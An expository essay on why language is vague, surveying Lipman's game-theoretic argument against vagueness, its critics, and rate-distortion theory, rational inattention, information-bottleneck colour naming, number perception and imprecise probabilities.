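In the airport example, saying "tall" with probability h is the same as choosing a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and saying "tall" if Mr X's height is above it. This is Borel's picture of a vague word, with a different curve. The players earn less than 0.5 on average with some thresholds and more with others, and they would do best to always use a threshold of 0.5.

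Lipman also considers messages that bear on a question without settling it. Suppose there are three possible states, and only the first two call for the same act. If the speaker uses one word for the first and third states and another for the second, a listener who hears the first word won't know which act to choose. A second theorem shows that the players can do at least as well by using the same word for any two states that call for the same preferences among acts.

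Neither theorem depends on how many words there are. A shortage of words makes the best language coarser, but its boundaries can stay sharp. The argument assumes that speaker and listener have the same interests. Other economists have shown that a noisy channel can help people communicate when their interests differ, but that doesn't explain why friends use vague words with each other. The argument also assumes that no message takes more effort to choose or understand than another, and that a word has no meaning beyond the way people use it.

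### Defences that fail inside the model

The theorem still applies if people can't see heights exactly, because h can stand for the speaker's estimate instead of the real height. This answers the most obvious defence of vague words. The best language might use "tall" for every estimate above 0.5. If the speaker has a probability for each possible height, the best language has an exact rule for which of these patterns of belief to call "tall". Lipman accepts that real people don't have such exact beliefs, but replacing them with sets of probabilities doesn't help the defence, because a rule could divide the sets just as exactly.

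A precise language could still call both a two-foot newborn and a seven-foot basketball player "tall" by having a separate threshold for each context, such as 6 foot 10 for professional basketball players. So the word's need to work in different contexts, which is another defence of vagueness, doesn't require it to be vague. The theorem applies within each context as long as the speaker and listener both know the context.

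Nobody could easily remember all those thresholds. Lipman replies that this favors vague words only if a vague meaning is easier to remember, and economists' models of limited memory don't include vague meanings as an option. These models can penalize complicated rules, which gives people a reason to use fewer words, but having fewer words makes a language coarser without making it vaguer.

The philosopher Mark Sainsbury suggested that people learn a word from its central cases and work outwards. Imagine newcomers to a society with an exact boundary for "tall". They might hear people call everyone below 5 foot 5 short and everyone above 6 foot 6 tall, but never see two people just on either side of the boundary. So they would learn a vague word from speakers who used a precise one. Lipman answers that the newcomers could look up the boundary in a dictionary and measure people. He adds that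 if each generation learned a vaguer version of the language, it is unclear why the language wouldn't eventually collapse.

This seems the weakest of Lipman's replies. A dictionary helps with words for height, but as Lipman concedes, the learning account is more appealing for words such as "nice" and "red", which are harder to quantify. Looking up a boundary and measuring someone also takes time, which the model leaves out.

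Lipman also answers the objection that vagueness can't be about communication because the sorites argument puzzles even a person thinking alone. He replies that someone who can't say whether a man is "tall" is unsure how others would classify the man or how best to describe him to them. On this view, there is a minimum height for tall people only if speakers decide to use "tall" that way.

### A vague view of the world

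Since none of these defences works in a standard model, Lipman concludes that people "have a vague view of the world" rather than a precise view that they communicate vaguely. Lipman knew of no model that represents vague knowledge, because even a mistaken learner in the standard models ends up with a precise belief. Xiao's overlapping groups are an attempt to represent vague knowledge.

Lipman thinks preferences may be vague in a similar way. Savage pointed out that nobody can be confident of having composed the ten-word telegram that suits them best. The number of possible telegrams is finite, but someone may still suggest a clear improvement that the sender never thought of. Similarly, the parties to a contract may require work "with all due speed" because they can't imagine everything that might happen, and a precise rule could later commit them to something they don't want.

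Lipman reaches this conclusion mostly by elimination. The theorem shows that vagueness can't be useful in a certain kind of model, but vagueness might still be a disadvantage that limited agents can't avoid, or it may be wrong to define vagueness as a mixed strategy. Most of the replies pursue one of these two possibilities.

### Forgetful and error-prone speakers

Franke, Jäger and van Rooij, in *Vagueness, Signaling & Bounded Rationality*, take the first approach. They keep Lipman's kind of game but limit what the players can do. The listener guesses a point on a line, and both players earn more the closer the guess is to the correct point.

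In Franke and colleagues' first model, each player remembers only the last 200 rounds and chooses the best response to them. The simulation has 500 possible states and three words. The players settle on a language where each word covers about a third of the line, but the boundaries drift as old rounds drop out of memory. The boundaries look blurred when averaged over 10,000 rounds, but at any given moment the speaker's boundaries are exact, much as in Baumgaertner's Recycle. Franke and colleagues therefore consider this model an inadequate account of vague words.

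Their second model makes the players' choices noisy. A player chooses option i with probability

P(i) = e^(λu_i) / Σ_j e^(λu_j),

where u_i is the expected payoff of option i and the sum is over all the options. If λ is zero, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best option. With λ = 20 and two words worth 1 and 0.9, the speaker picks the better one about 88% of the time. If the second word is worth only 0.5, the speaker almost never picks it. Mistakes are therefore most common where two words are nearly as good as each other. In a simulation with 100 states and λ = 20, each word gradually gives way to the next along the line. This happens at every moment, not only on average. Below a λ of about 4, the words carry no information at all.

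The noise explains why a vague language might persist, but it doesn't make the language useful. In the simplest version of the game, with two states, two words and a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, players at λ = 3 earn about 0.87 in their best equilibrium, while perfect players would earn 1. One word also still becomes a better choice than another at an exact point on the line. The speaker's slips cluster around that point, as a noisy thermometer's errors cluster around its cut-off. By the stricter standard, this looks more like error than vagueness.

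### Learning from similar cases

O'Connor (2013), in *The Evolution of Vagueness*, traces blurred boundaries to a way of learning that has advantages. In a standard model of learning, the speaker has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each word. To describe a state, she draws a ball from its urn and uses the word on it. If the listener responds well, she adds more balls for that word to the urn, which makes her more likely to use it again.

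O'Connor's learners also add balls to the urns of similar states. Suppose there are ten states and two words. In the first round, the speaker uses word 1 for state 5, and the response earns 4.61. She adds 4.61 balls for word 1 to the urn for state 5, 2.79 to each of the urns for states 4 and 6, and 0.62 to each of the urns for states 3 and 7. Her chance of using word 1 next time rises from 50% to 85% in state 5, 79% in states 4 and 6, and 62% in states 3 and 7.

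Generalising from one state to nearby ones blurs the boundaries between words, because each success near a boundary also strengthens the same word's link to states on the other side. But players who generalise learn much faster, because they also learn about states they haven't met. In a game with 1,000 states and four words, learners who generalised reached 89% of the best possible payoff after a million rounds, compared with 41% for learners who treated every state separately.

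The advantage of generalising can reverse with more time. In a game with 200 states and 40 words, the learners who generalised most did best after 100,000 rounds, but those who generalised little did better after ten million. O'Connor's result is therefore compatible with Lipman's theorem. The best precise language would still do better than the vague one, but a learner with limited time may never find it.

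O'Connor compares only two kinds of learning rule and acknowledges that a more sophisticated learner might combine speed with precision. For example, it could generalise widely at first and less as it gained experience. O'Connor also concedes that the model lacks higher-order vagueness, since its borderline cases have a clear beginning and end.

If vague speakers learn faster, they might replace precise speakers before the precise ones catch up. Correia and Franke, in *Towards an ecology of vagueness*, tested a version of this idea with two competing populations, one that perceived states exactly and one that sometimes mistook a state for a similar one. When everyone could learn from everyone else, the exact population gained ground in all 25 runs. It even learned sensible categories sooner than it would have alone, because it could copy its imprecise neighbours.

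When each population learned only from its own members, the imprecise one took over completely in eight of 25 runs. In six of those eight, the two populations had settled on nearly opposite codes, with one using a word for the low half of the line and the other using the same word for the high half. A lucky start may therefore have mattered as much as imprecision, and Correia and Franke found no single factor that decided which population won.

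### Searching with a vague description

Vague words might also help a listener search for something. In *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, van Deemter notes that speakers are likely to attach slightly different meanings to words such as "tall" and "blue". Suppose a listener has to find a "tall" man among 100 people, of whom she considers 20 tall, 20 borderline and 60 not tall. The speaker has a slightly lower standard for "tall", and the man is one of the listener's borderline cases. If she recognises only "tall" and "not tall", she checks the 20 tall people and then the other 80 in random order, which takes about 60 checks on average. If she checks the borderline cases right after the tall people, she needs about 30.

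Franke and colleagues object that such savings come from having three categories instead of two, and that even finer categories would save more. The objection seems right for this example. The listener would do just as well with a precise category for people slightly below her threshold, or by working down from the tallest person to the shortest. Her savings come from knowing that the speaker may draw the line elsewhere. If everyone shared one exact definition and could apply it, she would never have to look beyond the first group.

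### Words with open meanings

The other way to answer Lipman is to reject his definition of vagueness. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, argue that a mixed strategy isn't enough to make a word vague. Suppose a speaker calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half. By Lipman's definition both words are vague, but a square is a clear case of each. Similarly, a mathematician who randomly alternates between "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x" isn't being vague.

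Égré and Spector instead call a word vague if its meaning contains a value that the context doesn't fix. "Tall" means "at least t high", and "around 40" means "between 40 − t and 40 + t", where the listener doesn't know t. In their main example, a speaker has a rough idea of how many people attended an event. The number is a multiple of 10 from 0 to 80, and the listener starts out thinking all nine values are equally likely.

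A listener who hears "around 40" considers the possible values of t, which are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. All five allow an attendance of 40, four allow 30 or 50, three allow 20 or 60, and so on. If every combination of t and attendance is equally likely, the listener gets the probabilities in the last column. Where a row covers two numbers, each has the probability shown.

| Attendance | Speaker's belief | Listener after "between 10 and 70" | Listener after "around 40" |
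|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 30 or 50 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 or 60 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 or 70 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 or 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The speaker wants the listener's beliefs to be as close as possible to her own. Égré and Spector measure the gap by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of beliefs match. The divergence is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40", so the vague phrase conveys her beliefs more accurately. The divergence is infinite for any interval narrower than 10 to 70, because the listener would rule out a number that the speaker thinks is possible.

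The result depends heavily on that infinite penalty. "Between 30 and 50" has a 96% chance of being true, and a listener who believed it would give each of the three values a probability of a third. If we instead score a message by the average probability that the listener gives to the true number, "between 30 and 50" scores 0.32 and "around 40" scores 0.18. Égré and Spector's reason for the infinite penalty is that a cooperative speaker shouldn't say something that may be false, but people often accept a small risk of being wrong.

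Their account doesn't contradict Lipman's theorem. A speaker who always says "around 40" when she has the beliefs in the table is using a pure strategy, so Lipman would count her language as precise. Égré and Spector distinguish "making vague use of a word" from "making use of a vague word". In the postscript, Lipman agrees that the theorem doesn't separate the two, and doubts that they differ if meaning comes only from use. As for the mathematician, he replies that readers would understand both expressions perfectly, so neither would be vague in that setting.

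The more important disagreement is about the effort of speaking precisely. If the speaker could report her probabilities without effort, she could give the listener the second column of the table, and the gap between their beliefs would be zero. Lipman's theorem implies that, even with few words available, some exact way of dividing up the speaker's possible beliefs would serve both people at least as well as "around 40". Égré and Spector accept that their argument leaves out phrases such as "180 cm tall with a probability of 0.3", and that a full account would need to include the effort of using them. They also need to appeal to effort to explain why someone who knows that 103 people came might say "about a hundred".

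"Around 40" does well because it makes the listener's probabilities fall gradually on both sides of 40. An invented word that stood for exactly the probabilities in the last column would produce the same beliefs without having any borderline cases. I think this is a further difficulty, because the openness of t is only one way to produce that gradual fall, though perhaps an easy one for people.

Lipman's postscript also discusses a 2013 model by Andreas Blume and Oliver Board, in which the listener doesn't know which words the speaker can use. If a caller says "tall", he may mean that Mr X is very tall, or he may not know a better word. The message exactly reflects the combination of what the caller has seen and which words he can use, but the listener can't separate the two. Lipman thinks this model avoids the objection about reporting beliefs, because the vagueness comes from the speaker's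 limited vocabulary.

### Does vague wording save effort?

If vague words are useful because they save effort, it should be possible to measure the saving. Matt Green and Kees van Deemter, computer scientists at the University of Aberdeen, wanted to know whether programs that write reports from data should use vague words. *Vagueness as Cost Reduction* describes their first three experiments. Participants read an instruction such as "Choose the square with many dots" and picked one of the squares on a screen.

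In a pilot with 25 participants and fewer than ten dots per square, vague instructions had no overall effect on speed. When one square had four dots or fewer, people were faster with an exact number, perhaps because they can recognise such small numbers without counting.

The second experiment had 20 participants and larger numbers. One square always had 25 dots and the other had between 5 and 45. With "few" or "many", people took an average of 930 milliseconds to choose and made errors 4.5% of the time, compared with 1,246 milliseconds and 9.3% with exact numbers. The advantage of the vague words shrank as the difference between the squares grew, and disappeared at the largest difference.

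Two flaws in the experiment weaken its evidence that vague words save effort. With only two squares, "the square with many dots" could refer to only one of them, so there were no borderline cases. Also, only the precise instructions used numbers, so the saving may have come from avoiding numbers rather than from vagueness.

The third experiment, with 30 participants, dealt with both problems. It used three squares, with 16, 25 and 34 dots for example, and four kinds of instruction:

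| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| With a number | the square with 16 dots | a square with about 20 dots |
| Without a number | the square with the fewest dots | a square with few dots |

People took 1,911 milliseconds on average when the instruction had no number and 3,773 when it had one, but vagueness did not reliably change their speed. However, they chose the middle, borderline square more often after a vague instruction (21.9% of the time) than after a precise one (11.3%).

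Numbers may not fully explain the difference either. People can find the square with "the fewest dots" by comparing squares, but to find the one with "16 dots" they have to estimate or count. *The utility of vagueness*, by Green and van Deemter, reports an experiment in which 38 participants saw only instructions that contained numbers. Some instructions required matching ("6 dots" or "about 10 dots") and others required comparison ("fewer than 20 dots" or "far fewer than 20 dots"). Participants were reliably faster when comparing. Vagueness had no overall effect, although responses to "far fewer than 20" were slightly faster than responses to "fewer than 20". That may be because, when the squares had 6, 15 and 24 dots, the vague phrase clearly identified one square, while the precise phrase fit two.

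Earlier studies that seemed to favour vagueness have similar problems. *Why be vague?* (van Deemter and Green, 2013) describes two of them. One found that people made better use of hospital statistics when they also saw labels such as "fair" and "good", but a line on the chart showed exactly where each label began. The other found that people who wanted to lose weight lost more when they received their body mass index as a range instead of a single figure, but the range had exact ends, so it was coarse rather than vague.

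These experiments were fairly small and don't rule out a benefit from vagueness. An effect too weak to detect might still matter over a lifetime of conversation. But the time savings they found came mostly with features that precise wording can share, since participants followed "the fewest dots" about as easily as "few dots". The experiments also timed only the person following the instruction. Égré and Spector's argument depends on the effort a speaker would need to work out her probabilities and put them into words, and none of the participants had to describe anything.

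## Limited information capacity and gradual categories

Lipman's theorem shows that when a language can have only a few words, its speakers do at least as well with exact boundaries as with blurred ones. But engineers usually measure capacity in bits rather than words, and the standard solution under a limit in bits is a set of categories with gradual boundaries.

Bits measure uncertainty. A yes-or-no event with probability p has an entropy of

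H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event with a probability of 11% has an entropy of about half a bit. The mutual information between a fact X and a record C is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains, on average, after reading C. If an agent records fair coin tosses and gets a random 11% of them wrong, reading the record reduces the entropy of each toss from one bit to about half a bit, so the record carries about half a bit of information per toss.

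### Half a bit per toss

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, asks how few bits a record can carry if its errors have to stay small. Let d(x, c) be the cost of recording c when the truth is x. The agent chooses p(c|x), the probability of recording c when the truth is x, to minimise the mutual information while keeping the average cost below some limit. The solution is

p(c|x) = p(c) × e^(−βd(x, c)) / Z(x).

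Here p(c) is how often the agent records c overall, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how much errors matter compared with bits. When β is zero, the record does not depend on the truth, and when β is large, the agent almost always chooses the record with the smallest error.

Krishnamachari (2026) derives the answer for coins in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*. For a fair coin, an error rate of D requires at least 1 − H(D) bits per toss. With half a bit per toss, the lowest possible error rate is about 11%. β in the formula is then about 2.1, so after a toss of heads, "tails" has about an eighth of the weight of "heads".

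A simple way to use half a bit per toss is to record every second toss exactly and guess the rest. Half of the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 25%. Krishnamachari shows that no method that handles tosses in pairs can do better. One bit per pair allows only two records, so at most two of the four possible pairs are reproduced correctly, and each of the others contains at least one error.

### When the formula gives gradual categories

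With a coin there is nothing between heads and tails, so the formula gives random errors but no gradual change. For a gradual change, the cost of a mistake has to vary gradually too. Suppose a pool robot can report only "cool" or "warm", and the operator takes these to mean 19 and 23 degrees. The water is equally likely to be at 19, 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees, and the cost of a report is the square of the operator's error in degrees. By symmetry, the robot uses both words equally often, and the formula gives these probabilities of saying "warm":

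| β | 19° | 20° | 21° | 22° | 23° | Bits per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 0.05 |
| 0.125 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 0.25 |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 50% | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 0.80 |

With few bits, "cool" gradually gives way to "warm". With more bits, the change is almost a step.

This is nearly the same rule that Franke and colleagues used for their error-prone speakers, apart from the factor p(c). In their model the noise lowered everyone's payoff, whereas here it is part of the best solution, at least if information really has this cost.

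### Why bits differ from words

Lipman's proof depends on the payoff of a random rule being an average of the payoffs of exact rules. But mutual information is a convex function of the encoding for a fixed source, so a mixture of two encodings carries at most the average of their information, and usually less.

In the coin example, copying a toss carries one bit, and recording a fresh toss of another coin carries none. If the agent secretly picks one of these methods at random for each toss, the error rate is 25%, the same as when it records every second toss. But the record carries only 0.19 bits per toss instead of 0.5, because a reader can't tell which entries are copies. Including that information would take another 0.31 bits per toss without reducing the error rate, so an agent short of bits does better to leave it out and use the bits to improve accuracy.

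If the limit is on the number of categories, gradual categories can be no more informative than the best sharp ones. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) proves that when an agent sorts items into a fixed number of clusters that are meant to be as informative as possible about something else, at least one of the best solutions puts each item in exactly one cluster.

The value of gradual categories also depends on whether storage or communication is limited. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, measure the capacity needed to communicate a fact by mutual information, and the capacity needed to store a record of it by the entropy of the record. A record of coin tosses with random errors still contains one bit per toss, even though only half a bit is about the coin, so randomness saves no storage. When Strouse and Schwab use entropy instead of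 mutual information to measure the capacity used, the optimal categories are hard. On their synthetic data, hard categories also did about as well as soft ones when capacity was measured by mutual information. So an agent with a small memory may have no reason to use gradual categories, and an agent with limited communication capacity may gain little from them.

### Long codes with exact rules

A critic could object that the agent never needs to act at random, because by Shannon's theorem, exact rules can come as close as we like to the 11% limit if they handle enough tosses at once. Even handling four tosses at a time lowers the error rate from 25% to 18.75%. The agent uses one bit to record the majority result of the first three tosses and a second bit to record the fourth toss. Each of the first three tosses differs from the majority a quarter of the time, and the fourth is always recorded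 correctly.

When the first toss of a block is heads, the agent records it as tails if and only if the next two tosses are both tails. This happens to a quarter of the heads, so the errors would look random to someone who looked only at the first toss of each block. The probabilities in Shannon's formula similarly describe how single tosses relate to their records, which an exact rule can produce.

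Longer blocks come closer to the limit. According to *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (2011), a fair coin needs about (log n)/(2n) extra bits per toss with blocks of n tosses. For blocks of a thousand tosses, that is about 0.005 bits per toss. But the agent has to wait for all thousand tosses before it records the first one, and its code contains 2^500 possible records, too many to search one by one. Long codes are therefore of little use to a robot that has to respond to each pedestrian as she appears.

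This reply doesn't justify deliberate randomness, though. If a robot with a noiseless channel has to respond to one case at a time, its limit is the number of signals it can send, and Lipman's argument applies again. If the channel is noisy, the response to a single case is random. Suppose a wire flips 11% of the signals sent through it, which gives it a capacity of half a bit per signal. *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (2012) notes that sending each toss through such a wire without any code achieves the lowest possible error rate, whatever the block length. The agent then follows an exact rule, "send what you see", and all the randomness comes from the wire.

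The objection therefore mostly succeeds. A limit on the number of bits makes errors unavoidable, but the gradual probabilities can come from an exact rule applied to many cases or from noise in the channel.

### Paying for attention

Economists use the same mathematics in the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced around 2000. An agent can learn as much as it likes before choosing, but pays for each unit of information. According to *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), mutual information is the most widely used measure of that cost, largely because it is easy to work with. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017), the agent chooses option i with a probability proportional to

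p_i × e^(v_i/λ),

where v_i is the option's payoff, λ is the price of information, and p_i is how often the agent chooses that option on average. If information is free, as *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) explains, an agent with two options can always find out which one pays more, so its choice follows a sharp threshold. When information has a price, the agent may leave some uncertainty unresolved because removing it would cost too much.

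Suppose the pool robot earns $1 for correctly reporting whether the water is above 21 degrees and nothing for a mistake. Both answers are equally likely to be right, and each bit of information costs about 33 cents. The formula then gives the same result as the coin, with 89% of reports correct. If the water were below 21 degrees on fewer than 11% of days, the robot would do best to report "above" every day without looking.

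But the robot is right 89% of the time at both 30 degrees and 21.01 degrees. Its probability of reporting "above" jumps from 11% to 89% at the threshold, because every mistake is penalized equally and mutual information doesn't depend on how similar two temperatures are. Real thermometers and people make most of their mistakes close to the threshold. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) credits the mutual-information model with several predictive successes, but reports that critics consider it a poor measure of how hard it is to learn in some settings because it lacks this idea of perceptual distance.

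Limited capacity doesn't by itself produce a gradual boundary. The boundary in the earlier table is gradual because the penalty for a mistake was assumed to grow with the distance between the report and the truth. *The information bottleneck method* (Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek, 1999) makes a related criticism of rate-distortion theory, which provides no way to choose d(x, c) even though that choice determines which features of a signal matter.

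### Colour names

The information bottleneck replaces the free choice of d with a measure of how much a record reveals about something the agent cares about. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, applied it to words for colours. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. The speaker isn't certain of the exact shade, so each meaning is a bell-shaped cloud of probability around a point in a standard model of colour perception. An efficient language minimises

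I(M; W) − β × I(W; U).

The first term measures the language's complexity by how much information its words carry about the speaker's meanings. The second measures its accuracy by how much information they carry about the colours themselves. The solution again has the form p(w) × e^(−βd), where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the speaker means and what the listener understands. At any finite β, the model predicts soft categories.

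The data came mainly from the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialised societies named 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added English and excluded 15 of the languages from their quantitative comparison because some chips had too few responses. They compared their model with one that measures complexity by the number of colour terms and therefore predicts hard categories. In the table, lower numbers are better, and each is an average over languages they left out when estimating how often people need to mention each colour.

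| | Information bottleneck | Counting colour terms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the model's efficiency limit | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Mismatch with the full pattern of naming | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Mismatch with each chip's most common name | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The two models do equally well at predicting the most common name for each chip, so the bottleneck's advantage lies in predicting how speakers vary in naming the same chip. To check that the test wasn't too easy, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 artificial variants of each language by rotating its categories around the colour wheel. 93% of the real languages were more efficient than all of their variants.

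The languages all have β values only slightly above 1, and small differences in β account for much of the variation between them. As β rises, new categories appear, and at first people don't use them consistently. Agarabi and Dyimini both have six major colour terms, for example, but blue is well established in Dyimini, while Agarabi speakers agree on it much less. The model makes one clear mistake about the simplest languages in the survey, predicting a dominant yellow category that they lack.

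This is good evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient, but weaker evidence that limited capacity makes an individual's categories gradual. Zaslavsky and colleagues averaged the responses of each language's speakers into one representative speaker. If half the speakers have a sharp boundary on one side of a colour chip and half on the other, the representative speaker calls the chip "blue" 50% of the time, even though no actual speaker hesitates. The model also starts from blurred meanings, so the gradualness of its categories doesn't come only from the limit on information.

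Later work has extended the approach more than it has tested this point. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists applications to grammatical person, tense markers, and words such as "this" and "that", and *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) applies the approach to spatial prepositions. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) proposes that colour vocabularies could become efficient as people learn words from each other and use them to communicate.

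*On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) objects that the bottleneck model usually assumes an ideal listener and a noiseless channel, and that it ignores how often people need to talk about different things. The last objection is too strong for the colour study, which does account for these needs, though it uses the same distribution for every language and estimates it from the naming data. The assumption of a noiseless channel is a bigger problem, because a noisy channel is the clearest case in which an agent that handles one thing at a time can't avoid random responses.

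### Judging numbers at a glance

Experiments on perceived number test individuals more directly. People who glimpse a group of dots can usually say exactly how many there are if there are no more than about four. Above that, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number. In 2020, two psychologists showed that a single limit on information could produce both patterns, which psychologists often explain with two separate mental systems.

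Their model assumes that the need to represent a number n falls off as 1/n², so people deal with one object about 49 times as often as with seven. Rare numbers take more bits to identify. Picking out two takes about 2.7 bits, four takes 4.7 and ten takes 7.4. The model then finds the estimates with the smallest squared error that a fixed number of bits allows. The probability of estimating k when there are n dots has the familiar form

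p(k) × e^(−β_n (n − k)²),

where β_n depends on n and on the available bits. Small common numbers come out almost exact, and large ones get a spread of estimates.

The psychologists ran four online experiments and kept 100 participants in each after excluding the ten least accurate. On each of 150 trials, participants saw between 1 and 15 dots and typed how many they thought there were. Three of the experiments varied how long the dots stayed visible, from 40 to 640 milliseconds, and the fourth varied their contrast with the background. In the first experiment, the best fit was an information rate of about 49 bits per second up to a maximum of 4.2 bits, which is enough to identify three dots exactly and four almost exactly. Participants' individual limits ranged from 2.8 to 5.7 bits.

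At 49 bits per second, someone who sees the dots for 40 milliseconds gets only about two bits, so the model predicts errors even for very small numbers. The participants did make such errors, and their accuracy improved with longer exposure. The model fitted the data much better than the standard assumption that errors are always proportional to the number, even when that assumption allowed for viewing time. It was less accurate about average estimates, which changed more gradually with viewing time in people than in the model. It has also been hard to reconcile with an illusion in which objects look more numerous when they point the same way.

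*Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time* (Heng, Woodford and Polania, 2025) also explains number perception by limited capacity, and reports that its model predicts many features of human estimates. The model differs in that the brain receives a noisy signal on a logarithmic scale and interprets it by Bayesian inference. The spread of estimates in such a model comes from noise, much as it does with the wire that flips 11% of its signals.

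### Is a gradual category a vague one?

The number experiments give the best evidence that less information makes responses more gradual, but they don't involve vagueness. If there are nine dots and someone types "eight", the answer is wrong. Similarly, a coin that landed heads isn't a borderline case of tails, even if it is often recorded as tails. In both cases there is a definite fact, and limited information causes errors about it.

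The probabilities in the pool table are exact, even though "warm" has borderline cases. The robot switches from usually saying "cool" to usually saying "warm" at exactly 21 degrees. These probabilities also depend on the robot's capacity in a way that borderline cases don't. At 22 degrees, the robot says "warm" 73% of the time with a quarter of a bit of capacity and 99.97% of the time with 0.8 bits.

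Limited capacity might still be one of the causes of vagueness. If people don't have enough bits to represent a precise boundary between blue and green, their usage may never settle on one. On the semantic account, "blue" would then be vague because its meaning is unsettled, and limited capacity would help explain why it stayed unsettled.

The averaged colour data can't show whether this happens, because speakers who learned slightly different boundaries would produce the same pattern. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by asking each person to name the same chips many times, with different viewing times. If limited capacity is responsible, each person's boundary between blue and green should become more gradual as viewing time gets shorter. If the gradual pattern comes from differences between speakers, each person's boundary should stay fairly sharp but fall in a slightly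 different place from everyone else's.

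## Beliefs without exact probabilities

The pool robot had an exact probability for every water temperature. People are rarely in that position. Someone who thinks it will probably rain tomorrow may be unable to say whether her credence is 0.70 or 0.71. Perhaps she has an exact credence but can't identify it, or she has no exact credence.

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, called a credence "imprecise" if it is exact but nobody can measure it exactly, and "indeterminate" if there is no single number to measure. Strict Bayesians think a rational agent's beliefs should fit one probability distribution, so they treat a range such as 0.6 to 0.8 as a set of estimates of one exact but unknown number. Levi thought an agent could instead have several distributions, all of which it may use. Even an agent that knew its own mind perfectly could have indeterminate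 credences if its evidence didn't favour one number.

### An unknown number or no number

In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) gives readers five seconds to say how confident they are that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will produce exactly 425 heads. Most people could only offer something like "less than 1%". The probability is about one in three million, which anyone with the formula and a calculator can find. Since people could replace the range with a number if they had more time to compute, this credence is imprecise rather than indeterminate in Levi's terms.

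Levi didn't think such cases count against strict Bayesianism. Limits on memory and computation can stop an agent from meeting any standard of rationality, including one that allows several probability distributions. An agent that falls short may have an exact credence it can't identify, or it may be committed to one it hasn't calculated. The second description suits a robot better, since an engineer who searched its memory halfway through the calculation wouldn't find a finished number.

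According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2012 that evidence always supports an exact credence, but that agents with limited computing capacity needn't have one. The entry replies that her argument explains only some cases and doesn't rule out evidence that supports no exact credence.

Lyon's example of such evidence is an urn with 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a black ball is 0.3, but the probability of drawing a blue one could be anything from 0 to 0.7. Computing for longer doesn't narrow this range. Some philosophers would let the agent pick any number in it, while others think the agent's credence should be the whole range.

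Lyon then changes the example so that the agent hears only that there are "about 30" black balls. The upper limit of the range for blue is now about 0.7 rather than an exact number. Lyon calls this a vague credence and thinks it is the usual case, because so much of what people know comes from vague statements by others. The argument relies on Lyon's undefended assumption that a credence should match the character of the evidence.

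A critic could reject that principle and turn "about 30" into exact probabilities, as Égré and Spector's listener does with "around 40". But this requires a probability for each precise meaning the phrase could have, and the evidence doesn't provide those probabilities. Lyon's case for vague credences is therefore plausible, but it has little to do with computing limits, because an agent with unlimited computing time would have the same difficulty with the same words.

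### Acting on a set of probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents one agent's beliefs. Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities* that whatever is true of every distribution in the set is true of the agent's beliefs. When the agent learns something, it updates each distribution in the usual way. The set contains more information than a list of probability ranges. If an agent knows nothing about a coin, its ranges for heads and tails both run from 0 to 1, but the two probabilities add up to 1 in every distribution.

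Suppose a bet costs 4 and pays 10 if it rains, and the agent's probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the probability is p, the expected gain is 10p − 4, which runs from −1 to 2. Mahtani discusses two rules for choices like this:

- The worst-case rule, or maximin, compares the lowest expected gain of each option. Accepting the bet has a lowest expected gain of −1 and refusing it has 0, so the agent should refuse.
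- The permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Accepting is best if p is above 0.4 and refusing is best if p is below 0.4, so the agent may do either.

The worst-case agent would also refuse to sell this bet for 4, since the seller's expected gain ranges from −2 to 1. It buys only below 3 and sells only above 6. An agent with one exact probability is always willing to take at least one side of a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a problem for exact probabilities, because someone who has suspended judgement should be able to decline both sides.

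Under the permissive rule, the agent may still accept or refuse the bet after a small discount. At a price of 3.90, for example, the expected gain ranges from −0.9 to 2.1, so either choice is allowed. An indifferent agent would take the bet as soon as it became slightly cheaper.

The rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the agent can choose one of three free tickets. One pays 10 if it rains, one pays 10 if it stays dry, and one pays 4.50 either way. The rain ticket is worth between 3 and 6 and the dry ticket between 4 and 7, so the worst-case rule requires the agent to take the 4.50. The permissive rule forbids that choice, because for any probability of rain, the better of the other two tickets is worth at least 5. If the agent may toss a fair coin to choose between the rain and dry tickets, it can guarantee an expected 5, and both rules allow that.

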